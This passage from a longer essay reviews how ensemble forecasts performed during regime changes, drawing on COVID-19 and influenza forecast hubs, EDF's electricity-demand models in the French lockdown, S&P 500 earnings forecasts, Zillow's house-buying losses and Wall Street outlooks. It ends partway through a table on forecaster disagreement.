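A forecast hub is a shared system to which independent teams send forecasts in one format. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to climate modelling. Epidemiologists had used it for dengue and influenza before April 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a university laboratory.

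Each team gives its forecast for a given place and week as a set of quantiles. A team's 97.5th percentile for cases in Ohio, for example, is the number it thinks the count has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the team's 95% interval. The hub takes the median across teams at each quantile level and publishes the results as its ensemble. This is the quantile averaging described in the theory section, with a median in place of the mean.

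In the 2024–25 season, the CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, asked for 23 quantiles for each of three future weeks in each of 53 places, so a complete weekly entry had 3,657 numbers. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 38 models had enough forecasts for the CDC to evaluate.

The median protects the ensemble from bad entries. Suppose five models put the 97.5th percentile of next week's cases at 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 6,000. The median is 1,100 and the mean is 2,040. Using the median spares users a useless range if the 6,000 comes from a software error, but it removes a warning if the 6,000 comes from the only model that includes a new variant.

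Errors seem to be the more common problem. The European hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2021 because a few odd forecasts were making the combined forecast's ranges extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later compared the two methods on forecasts of deaths one week ahead. The mean's score was 1.81 times the baseline's and the median's was 0.61 times, where lower is better.

The US hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy, behaviour and the virus, but most models assumed a particular course for all three, sometimes implicitly.

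### American case forecasts, 2020–21

Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly Covid-19 cases at county, state and national level in the United States, made from July 2020 to December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline forecast of no change. The hub's ensemble was one of six models that beat it at both state and national level.

But coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50 percent when cases were rising fast in three waves: winter 2020, the Delta variant in 2021 and the Omicron variant at the end of that year. In many of the worst weeks, the ensemble's forecasts moved in the right direction but too slowly. They also missed a steep fall in January 2021.

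In September 2021 the hub stopped including case forecasts for more than a week ahead in its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. In December the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts altogether. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, case counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

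The forecaster's dilemma applies here, since growth phases are weeks chosen by their outcome. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble's 50% and 80% intervals also covered far too few outcomes over the full period, which included calm weeks.

Some failures had causes other than a new variant. Cold weather and changing behaviour were enough to make the forecasts badly overconfident during the winter 2020 wave, which began before any major variant had spread widely in the United States.

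Only three of the 26 models let social distancing and similar habits change during the forecast period. Yet people cut their contacts when hospitals fill up and resume them when the danger seems past, and governments tighten and lift restrictions. The other 23 models held behaviour fixed, so they would tend to miss the resulting changes in growth together.

Combining forecasts by their median reduces the influence of the few models that include a shift. If three of 26 models include one, the mean of all 26 moves by about 12 percent of the shift. The median may hardly move, because a forecast far above the median affects it no more than one slightly above it.

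Including behaviour in a model doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Only one of the three models that included it beat the baseline at both state and national level. Lopez and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of this or any other modelling choice, because teams described their methods only briefly and often changed them.

One entry, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble on most measures. It was itself a combination of three machine-learning models, and its team set the weights by hand each week. Its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical level. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so nobody knows how the model would have done against Delta or Omicron.

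The no-change baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling, but only because its ranges were wider. The ensemble scored better on average than the baseline in every phase. It was therefore a sensible choice among the available forecasts, but it was still too unreliable for the CDC to keep publishing.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best weighted interval score of the 28 entries, at 0.61 times the baseline's, and the closest single model's score was 0.63 times the baseline's. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes.

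Deaths lag infections by longer than reported cases do, and 24 of the 28 entries used case counts as an input. When infections jumped, modellers could see the jump in the case counts before they had to forecast its effect on deaths, while case forecasters had no comparable early signal.

The European hub shows the same contrast over a period that includes the first Omicron wave. Sherratt and colleagues scored forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. These are the ensemble's median scores relative to the baseline:

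| Target | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One Covid-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay stable through several rounds of infection. The European ensemble beat 83 percent of the individual models' scores for cases and 91 percent for deaths. These figures are averages over a year, so they don't isolate the weeks when a variant took over.

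Cramer and colleagues report that the ensemble's one-week forecasts of American deaths had their worst average score in mid-January 2021, when nine of 26 other models beat it. Its four-week forecasts did worst for early December 2020, when 15 of 26 beat it. This fits the theory section's formula, in which more members beat the average when they all share a large error.

The 15 would have been hard to pick beforehand. Every model had the best forecast for some place and week, and the ensemble had it least often. But the ensemble was the only model that ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time.

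The ensemble's forecasts of deaths were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some fast-moving waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

### New variants

When a faster-spreading variant takes over, the growth rate of the epidemic shifts. The total case count can hide this for weeks. Suppose an old variant is shrinking by 10 percent a week while a new one, which starts with 5 percent of cases, grows by 50 percent a week:

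| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 7,695 | 1,125 | 8,820 |
| 4 | 6,233 | 2,531 | 8,764 |
| 6 | 5,049 | 5,695 | 10,744 |

In week 2 the total falls by 5 percent. A model that extends this trend forecasts about 7,100 cases for week 6, and a no-change forecast gives 8,820. Both are too low, and the trend model is worse, although it usually looks more sophisticated. Any number of models fitted only to the total will make much the same mistake. A forecaster who knows the new variant's share and growth can predict the rise.

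Something similar happened in Germany in early 2021, when cases fell until late February and then rebounded as the Alpha variant became dominant. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* explains that people were already discussing a possible resurgence, since Alpha had spread in Britain and Denmark. But German data on Alpha's share of cases were patchy, and many teams had not designed their models for more than one variant. Only two teams forecasting for Germany added Alpha to their models, both from 1 March, when the rise was already visible. One of their models then went from giving the lowest forecast of all to giving the highest.

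One model's forecast of 15 February did show an upturn. The model extrapolated growth county by county and may have picked up early rises in a few states. But it had already forecast upturns during the same decline that didn't come. Over the study's twelve weeks, its two-week case forecasts for Germany had the worst score of any model, about 50 percent above the baseline's. Singling it out for predicting the rise caused by Alpha would therefore rely on hindsight.

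Four teams contributed to Australia's national ensemble over the pandemic. In early June 2022, its forecasts showed cases falling in every state and territory, in line with recent case counts. On 16 June the teams received genetic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster BA.5, a new form of Omicron, was spreading. They added the estimate to the models that simulate transmission. The next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, although the case counts didn't yet show a rise. Cases began to increase later that month.

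*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that this helped convince officials that the decline wouldn't last. The genetic data contributed more than averaging did, since the same member models had forecast the wrong direction a few days earlier. This supports Hendry and Clements's advice to pool information, where possible, when an explanatory variable shifts.

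The same group's forecasts of Omicron's first wave, around the start of 2022, had been too low during the surge and then too high, and had put the peaks about two weeks too late. The simulation models didn't properly allow for weaker vaccine protection, rapid changes in the share of infections reported as cases, or reduced contact during the school holidays. Relaxing the assumptions about immunity and reporting didn't correct the timing.

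Over the whole period, the Australian ensemble ranked first or second about two-thirds of the time and in the top three 98.7 percent of the time. But it had three members on average, so there were usually only four forecasts to rank, including its own, and a forecast ranked at random would have come first or second half the time.

### Lockdowns and other policy changes

A change in restrictions can shift the growth rate as abruptly as a new variant can. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) scored ten weeks of forecasts from autumn 2020, using an evaluation method they had fixed in advance. In early November Germany introduced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. Cases levelled off, but many models and the ensemble kept forecasting growth.

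One of the forecasts that adapted faster was an average of predictions by experts and laypeople, who could take news of the restrictions into account before the restrictions affected the data. That may not be why it adapted faster, though, because two models that ignored the restrictions also adapted quickly.

The follow-up study covers early 2021, when restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. The table shows the ensemble's weighted interval score for cases divided by the baseline's, calculated from the two studies' results:

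| Forecast | Autumn 2020 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, one week ahead | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Germany, two weeks ahead | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Poland, one week ahead | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Poland, two weeks ahead | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Germany's two-week forecasts fit the idea that policy changes make forecasts less accurate. They were hardly better than the baseline in autumn 2020 but clearly better in early 2021. The ensemble's central forecasts for autumn were about 15 percent less accurate than assuming no change. But Poland also tightened restrictions that autumn, and its results were almost the same in both periods. Each figure is based on at most twelve weeks, and a no-change forecast was easier to get right in Germany because cases were flat for about half of the autumn period.

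The Polish government closed daycare centres, hair salons and sports facilities on 27 March 2021, and cases peaked within about a week. Most models and the ensemble predicted that cases would keep rising, but two models from Polish teams predicted the peak quite well. Both simulated individual people, and their teams had expected the new restrictions and possible seasonal effects.

This is one of the few cases where someone might have had good reason to pick the better forecasts in advance, because these teams had tailored their models to Poland with unusual care. But the two models clearly outperformed the ensemble only at longer horizons.

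Over both periods combined, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead covered the outcome in 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Outcomes fell outside the intervals about six times as often as intended in Germany and more than nine times as often in Poland.

### Influenza, where the rules change less

Seasonal influenza is a useful comparison because policy and the virus usually change less within a season. But influenza was not entirely ordinary after the pandemic. Very little circulated in 2020–21, the next two seasons came at unusual times, and forecasters were using a new series of hospital admissions with little past data.

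Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the FluSight ensemble ranked second in the first of these seasons and fifth in the next. Its 95% intervals covered fewer outcomes than they should have, especially at longer horizons:

| Weeks ahead | Coverage, 2021–22 | Coverage, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.32% | 85.79% |
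| 2 | 86.11% | 81.64% |
| 3 | 85.15% | 78.78% |
| 4 | 83.33% | 77.85% |

Coverage in some weeks was much lower than the season averages. In 2022–23, admissions rose sharply in October and November and peaked at 26,600 a week in early December. In the ensemble's worst week of that season, coverage was 29 percent one week ahead and 15 percent four weeks ahead, compared with lows of 75 and 62 percent in 2021–22. An early but otherwise recognizable influenza wave produced failures as severe as those in the Covid-19 case forecasts.

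Only one model kept the coverage of its 95% prediction intervals above 80% from October 2022 to January 2023, and it relied on human judgement. It didn't submit enough forecasts for Mathis and colleagues to include it in the full evaluation. Together with the German result, this suggests that people may adapt faster than models when a trend changes. This evidence is weak, because the researchers identified both forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and the American one may just have had wide intervals.

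A better test is to choose a model in one season and follow it into the next. The most accurate model in 2021–22, from Carnegie Mellon University, scored 0.74 relative to the baseline, while the ensemble scored 0.82. In 2022–23 the same model again beat the ensemble, scoring 0.67 against 0.77, and its four-week coverage was 87 percent, compared with 78 percent for the ensemble. Switching from the ensemble to the Carnegie Mellon model after the first season would therefore have improved forecasts in the second.

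But the model that won in 2022–23 had done slightly worse than the baseline the year before. Only the Carnegie Mellon model beat the ensemble in both seasons.

FluSight forecasts did better in later seasons. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 81% of state-level outcomes in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. Although the 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, the ensemble's score relative to the baseline was 0.60, its best of the three seasons.

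The improvement suggests that rapid change harms forecasts less once forecasters have more experience with a data series, although the study doesn't test this explanation. The study also omits the first weeks of each season, including the steep rise in autumn 2022, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between seasons of how the ensemble handles a sudden start.

### Weighting models by past accuracy

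The hubs' ensembles weight all members equally. A trained ensemble gives more weight to models with better recent scores, so it should be more accurate if the best models stay the best.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) found that training the ensemble worked well for American deaths, where the member models' accuracy was good and stable, but less well for cases, where accuracy varied from week to week.

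Weighting brought no clear benefit at other hubs either. The weighted American case ensemble didn't beat the simple median. In Germany and Poland, weights based on recent scores fluctuated too much to help clearly in either period. In the European data, weighting made the median's four-week case forecasts worse, raising their score relative to the baseline from 0.78 to 0.86.

Frutos and colleagues tested trained weights on influenza forecasts. They measured each model's score relative to the baseline over the last two, four or six weeks, and made its weight proportional to exp(−θ × score). When θ is zero, all models get the same weight. When θ is 5, a model with a score of 0.7 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with a score of 1. Each week they chose the value of θ that would have worked best over the recent window, and they capped any one model's weight at 30 percent.

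These are the scores for national forecasts, relative to the untrained median. A figure below 1 means that training helped.

| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2-week window | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4-week window | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6-week window | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2-week window | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4-week window | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
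| Mean, 6-week window | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one of the six trained versions beat the untrained ensemble every season, but with that many versions, this is weak evidence that training helps. The median with a four-week window narrowly won in 2022–23 but was the worst of the six in 2023–24, when the median with a six-week window won. That version was then the worst of the six the following season. A forecaster who used each season's winner in the next season would have done worse than the untrained median both times.

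The evidence for training is stronger in state forecasts, where both versions with a two-week window beat the untrained median in all three seasons, by 2 to 13 percent. Short windows let the weights change quickly, which may suit seasons with rapid changes. Frutos and colleagues still think the untrained median may be preferable until one trained method proves consistently better.

Training also can't help at the start of a new season or epidemic. Models change from year to year, so the weights have to start from scratch each season. The tests began only after six weeks of submissions, which in 2022–23 left too little time to compare all the methods before the peak.

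### The Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub specified some of the uncertain conditions about variants and policy and asked teams what would happen under them, rather than asking for one forecast that allowed for everything. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. As with central banks' scenarios, the hub didn't claim that any scenario would happen.

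Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked the hub's assumptions separately from its projections. The actual value fell between the hub's two assumed levels for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could compare with later data.

New variants were the main problem. They invalidated important assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks (median 16) after the projections began. It also took about five weeks to turn scenarios into published projections. Omicron emerged during that period in one round, and the hub cancelled the round.

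The hub also combined its members differently. From the fourth round on, its main ensemble averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each outcome, after removing the highest and lowest values. As the theory section explains, this widens the range when models disagree. These are the results for the 95% intervals:

| Target | Ensemble coverage | Median coverage of individual models |
|---|---|---|
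| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

This is a large improvement, and it shows how overconfident the individual models were. The ensemble was among the three best forecasts in 39 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues also found that it beat the two other methods they tried for combining the same projections, one of which was a median of quantiles.

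However, the results provide little evidence about accuracy at a regime change, because Howerton and colleagues scored the projections only where the assumptions had stayed close to reality. They excluded every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, then kept only the scenarios nearest to what happened, which left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. This selection makes sense for testing the models, but a planner in 2021 couldn't have known which 31% to rely on. Even in that 31%, about one outcome in five fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval.

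After Omicron, every set of scenarios from the hub's thirteenth round on included the possible arrival of a variant that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues judged that the four rounds with this change remained valid throughout, although they couldn't check the assumptions about immune escape against data.

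## Company records of earnings, demand, house prices and markets

Unlike epidemic hubs, which publish every forecast they collect, companies keep most of their forecasts private, and few volunteer the ones that failed. The public record comes mainly from firms that had to report a loss, researchers with a successful method to describe, and outsiders who tracked forecast accuracy. It shows how some forecasts performed at a regime change, but we can't use it to estimate how often company forecasts fail.

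### Earnings forecasts in 2008–09 and 2020

The data firm FactSet combines stock analysts' forecasts of company profits into one figure for the earnings per share of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Mistakes about single companies mostly cancel in the total, but a mistake about the whole economy doesn't.

FactSet compared 25 years of start-of-year earnings forecasts with the earnings companies later reported. The forecasts were 6.2 percent too high on average, mostly because of four years: 2001 (36 percent too high), 2008 (43 percent), 2009 (29 percent) and 2020 (27 percent). Without those years, the average falls to about 1 percent.

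Before the pandemic, FactSet considered adjusting the 2020 forecast for the average overestimate up to then, 6.9 percent. Even after that correction, the forecast would have been about 19 percent too high.

A forecast of unchanged earnings would have been more accurate than the analysts' forecasts in both crises. Butters (2020), in *Earnings Insight*, put the fall in earnings at 25.5 percent in 2008 and an estimated 13.7 percent in 2020. The no-change forecast would therefore have been about 34 percent too high in 2008 and 16 percent too high in 2020. But forecasters had little reason to prefer it beforehand, because earnings had grown by an average of 10 percent a year over the previous decade. Butters's estimate implies that analysts began 2020 expecting growth of roughly 10 percent, so extending the trend would have produced about the same error as the consensus.

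Analysts made the 2009 earnings forecast after the financial crisis had struck, and it was still far too high. In the first half of 2009 they cut it by 24.4 percent, which by a rough calculation left it within 3 percent of the outcome. FactSet's *Record High Cuts to S&P 500 EPS Estimates for CY 2020* reports that analysts cut their 2020 forecasts by even more in the first half of that year. It was the largest such cut since FactSet's records began in 1996, and forecasts fell in all 11 sectors of the index.

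The analysts' mid-2020 forecast was too pessimistic, falling at least 4 percent below the outcome by the same calculation. With nearly all results in for the fourth quarter, earnings were 14.5 percent above forecasts, compared with a five-year average of 6.3 percent, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2021). A correction based on the large overestimate at the start of the year would have made these later forecasts worse.

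Market strategists forecast the index's earnings from the state of the economy, while other forecasters add up estimates for individual companies. Business Insider reports that both groups vastly overestimated earnings in 2008 and 2009.

Analysts' work can still be useful at such times. Loh and Stulz (2018), in *Is Sell‐Side Research More Valuable in Bad Times?*, found that share prices react more to analysts' revisions in bad times, especially for companies that are hard to value. Analysts also publish longer and more frequent reports, and their earnings forecast errors fall relative to uncertainty.

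That last finding concerns relative accuracy, like Buiter and Rahbari's defence of inflation forecasts, so the errors themselves may still have grown. The reaction of share prices shows that investors learned something from the revisions, but not that the forecasts were right. An analyst who overestimates every airline's profits by 30 percent may still identify the airline in most trouble, which helps an investor choose between shares more than it helps them decide how much to invest in shares.

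Some of the analysts' error also seems avoidable. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* describes a machine-learning model whose forecasts of earnings growth were 63 percent more accurate than the median analyst's. The model used only data available at the time and departed from the survey forecast only when doing so had improved accuracy in a test just beforehand. This makes its result better evidence than that of a model chosen in hindsight. But the 63 percent is an overall figure, so it doesn't show how the model did in the first months of a crisis.

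### Electricity demand during the French lockdown

Electricity demand changed just as abruptly in 2020, but its forecasters recovered within weeks. When France locked down in March, demand fell and weekdays began to look like Saturdays. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), by researchers at EDF, the country's main electricity provider, tested ways of coping with the change. It started from the kind of model EDF normally uses, which adds up the effects of temperature, the calendar and recent demand. Such models are usually off by about 1 percent. In the first weeks of the lockdown they were off by about 5 percent, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

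Most of the remedies kept the model's structure and updated the strength of each effect as new data came in. One tool for this is the Kalman filter, which compares each forecast with the outcome and then adjusts its estimates. The adjustment is larger when the estimates are assumed to be more uncertain. In a simple case, a forecast that is 10 units too high might lower the next one by 1 unit in calm times, but by 9 units if the forecaster has raised the assumed uncertainty to account for a break that has just occurred.

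Another version of the French model applied the changes seen in demand in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days of the French lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. Before the lockdown, the standard model's typical error had been 1,085.

Obst and colleagues also added a deliberately crude member, which forecasts every day as if it were a Saturday. They then combined all twelve forecasts, using weights that respond continuously to each member's past accuracy. These are the average errors as a percentage of demand:

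| Forecast | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

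The combination's error doubled in the first month, while the standard model's grew about three and a half times. In the theory section's example of a shared miss, the average had the larger proportional increase in error. Here the members responded differently to the change, so averaging had more individual error to remove.

The Saturday model was the least accurate member in that month, but without it the combination did worse than the best single model. The other members were forecasting too much demand and the Saturday model too little, so their errors offset each other. After the first month, when the other members had adapted, the Saturday model made the combination slightly worse.

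This test on past data makes the methods look somewhat better than they would in real use. The researchers used actual temperatures, where a real forecaster would have had only weather forecasts. They also knew when the lockdown had begun and that weekdays had come to resemble Saturdays, though a forecaster could have learned both within days.

### The post-Covid forecasting competition

A competition on IEEE DataPort, a data platform of the engineering society IEEE, removed most of this hindsight. Teams forecast hourly electricity demand in an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a million people. Each day from 18 January to 16 February 2021, they received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast every hour of the following day before the organizers released that day's data. The team with the lowest average absolute error won.

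Two of the three EDF researchers entered and won, as they describe in de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They began with four types of model: an autoregressive model, which predicts demand from its own past values, a linear regression, an additive model like EDF's, and a small neural network. They made seven versions of each, one fixed and the others updated in different ways. They then combined all 28, with separate weights for each hour of the day. The table shows average errors in megawatts for the fixed versions and for one of the simplest updating methods, a Kalman filter that lets every effect drift at the same rate:

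| Model | Fixed since January 2020 | Updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Combination of all 28 versions | – | 10.9 |

Updating halved the linear model's error. Combining then improved on the best single model by only about 3 percent. How well the individual models adapted therefore mattered much more than averaging, which agrees with the simulations of Eklund and colleagues. Still, with the combination, the team did not have to know in advance which version would do best, and the ranking had been different on earlier data.

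The 28-model combination is a simplified version of the entry, which drew on 72 models. When the team added models one at a time, the error fell sharply at first and then slowly rose, so they kept only some of them.

De Vilmarest and Goude also kept changing the procedure during the competition. On 8 February, for example, they relied on one model because it had been by far the best in the previous week, and the next day they went back to an average. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept the first version. They concluded that they had reacted to too short a stretch of data and should have trusted the automatic weights.

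Other entries support the general approach. The next two teams had errors of 11.85 and 11.89 megawatts, according to the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. The third-placed entry also combined models using continuously updated weights, as Ziel (2022) describes in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition*.

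This is the clearest case in the company record of a combined forecast working well after a regime change. But the competition began ten months after the break, so it measured the recovery rather than the initial error. The test month may also have been easy to forecast. The fixed autoregressive model's error was 27.0 megawatts in the two months before the pandemic and only 14.6 during the competition, although nobody had refitted it.

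Electricity forecasters also learn unusually fast. They received nearly 1,500 half-hourly readings in the first month of the French lockdown. An earnings analyst receives one report a quarter from each company, and a break may end before the second arrives.

### Zillow's house-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through its Zillow Offers programme. It made owners cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. To set each offer, it had to forecast what the house would sell for three to six months later.

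Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percent of breaking even on each house it bought and resold. It made 5.76 percent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5 and 7 percent in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, that is a change from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000 to $28,000. In November 2021 it announced that it would close its home-buying programme (Zillow Group, 2021).

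Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on an earnings call that the company had tested its plan with historical data and many simulations. Its price forecasts still missed in both directions by more than it had modelled as possible. Barton mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices, and said it would be naive to assume that such disruptions wouldn't happen again.

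Zillow's home-buying programme was growing fast when it failed. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 for each house bought in that period. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on houses in the fourth quarter and to spend $175 million to $230 million on closing the programme, which would bring the total, including the third-quarter reduction, to between $719 million and $799 million. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

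Zillow is weak evidence about combined forecasts. Its offers came from an algorithm with input from human pricing specialists, and its published figures show profit per house, not the accuracy of each forecast, so outsiders cannot tell whether a simple baseline would have done better. The case is more useful as an example of shared error across purchases. If the model misprices each house by 10 percent, too high or too low at random, the average error over 9,680 houses is only about 0.1 percent. But if it overestimates the whole market by 5 percent, buying more houses does not reduce that error and puts more money at stake.

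Even random errors in a buyer's offers may not cancel out, because owners choose whether to accept. They are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so this kind of selection could have had a large effect.

### Were Zillow's models to blame?

Shareholders who sued Zillow allege instead that managers overrode the model. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarizes their allegations. They say Zillow had fallen behind competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to speed up its buying. Managers added as much as 7 percent to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow also cut back renovations and paid lower rates for them, so contractors turned down jobs. Unsold houses piled up,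 which raised costs and left Zillow more exposed to a market slowdown.

According to the *Zillow Amended Complaint*, managers thought the model was pricing houses too low for current conditions and causing Zillow to miss its targets. The large profit in the second quarter fits that belief. If they were right, they corrected a forecast that had been too low and ended up with offers that were too high. Adjusting a forecast by its latest error is risky when conditions are changing quickly, and a sales target that pushed in the same direction increased that risk.

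If the alleged additions had raised every offer by 7 percent, they would account for the expected loss of 5 to 7 percent, and the algorithm's own prices would have roughly broken even. But 7 percent was the maximum, and the court's summary doesn't include an average. Zillow would also have bought fewer houses if it had offered less, so we can't work out how the model would have done just by subtracting the additions.

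No trial had tested these allegations when the judge paused the case in November 2024. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* reports that the court found Zillow's statements about its algorithms potentially misleading, given the alleged human additions. The court later let shareholders sue as a group, and Hagens Berman (2024), a law firm representing them, says the judge paused the case to allow an appeal.

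Zillow's finance chief also partly blamed the company for overestimating how quickly it could expand, on top of an industry-wide shortage of renovation workers. When delays postpone a sale, the company needs a price forecast further ahead than the model's three to six months. Most likely, forecast errors started the trouble and the decision to buy quickly made it expensive, but the public evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

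### Year-ahead market outlooks

Each December, banks, asset managers and political-risk firms publish outlooks for the coming year. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of them, published over ten years by fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the IMF. A second researcher scored each outlook independently. Only 16 percent, or about 22, named the event that later moved markets, and only three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio.

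Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has a commercial interest in showing that established forecasters do badly. The second scorer reduces the risk of biased grading, but choosing the event after the year is over still creates the forecaster's dilemma that Lerch and colleagues describe. We also can't say whether 16 percent is low without knowing how many events each outlook named, because a firm that lists fifty risks will name the right one more often than a firm that lists three.

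The effective sample is also smaller than the number of outlooks because many of the misses share one cause, as in the recession counts. About 13 or 14 outlooks cover each year, and the same event affects all of them.

Mouynes also notes that banks expected the S&P 500 to gain in 2022, when it fell 19 percent, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when it rose 24 percent. Large misses are normal. CFA Institute's *How to Beat the 2020 Year-End Forecasts* (2020) reports that professionals' forecasts of the index's return missed by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of 20 years.

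Share prices are very hard to predict. Suppose yearly returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 17 points. Even a forecaster who knew the true average and predicted it every year would miss by more than 10 points in about 11 years out of 20. Most of these misses can therefore be explained without a regime change. In 2024, for example, company analysts expected a rise of 7.9 percent and strategists expected 1.9 percent. Klement's *Let me fix those forecasts for you* gives the outcome as 23 percent.

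In *The Annual Business Week Stock Market Forecasts*, LeCompte examined forecasts by experts whom *Business Week* invited each December. For 1997 to 2008, their forecasts of the S&P 500 missed by an average of 18.4 percent, while a mechanical extension of the trend missed by 14.8 percent. The period included two market crashes, but twelve years is a short record for such volatile prices.

The consensus can also do well. investingLive's *Who were the best 2025 forecasters* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citi and Morgan Stanley all forecast that the index would end 2025 at 6,500. In mid-December it stood at 6,831, so they were only 4.8 percent too low. Because the four forecasts were identical, averaging them was no more accurate than using any one of them.

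Mouynes observes that last year's outlook often disappears when the new one comes out. Firms have more reason to remove embarrassing outlooks than successful ones, so anyone who scores only the outlooks still online may overestimate how often the firms were right.

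## Measurements of shared error, and whether disagreement gives warning

Before an outcome is known, a user can see how much a panel's members disagree, but not how large their shared error will be. Afterwards, researchers can use records of individual forecasts to compare the two and check whether disagreement changed early enough to serve as a warning.

### How much of the error is shared

Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, tracked individual forecasts from roughly 15 to 35 economists in each country from October 1989 to October 2006. They measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the forecasts. For inflation over the next year, this range averaged 0.3 percentage points, so half the panel was typically within about 0.15 points of the consensus.

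The economists' errors were much larger than that. By the Krogh and Vedelsby identity, the variance of the forecasts divided by the members' average squared error is the share of the squared error that averaging removes. The last column estimates this share from the averages in the study, assuming that forecasts follow a normal distribution:

| Country | Interquartile range of inflation forecasts | Members' average squared error | Share that averaging removes |
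|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.34 | 1.87 | 3% |
| France | 0.21 | 0.43 | 6% |
| Germany | 0.24 | 0.81 | 4% |
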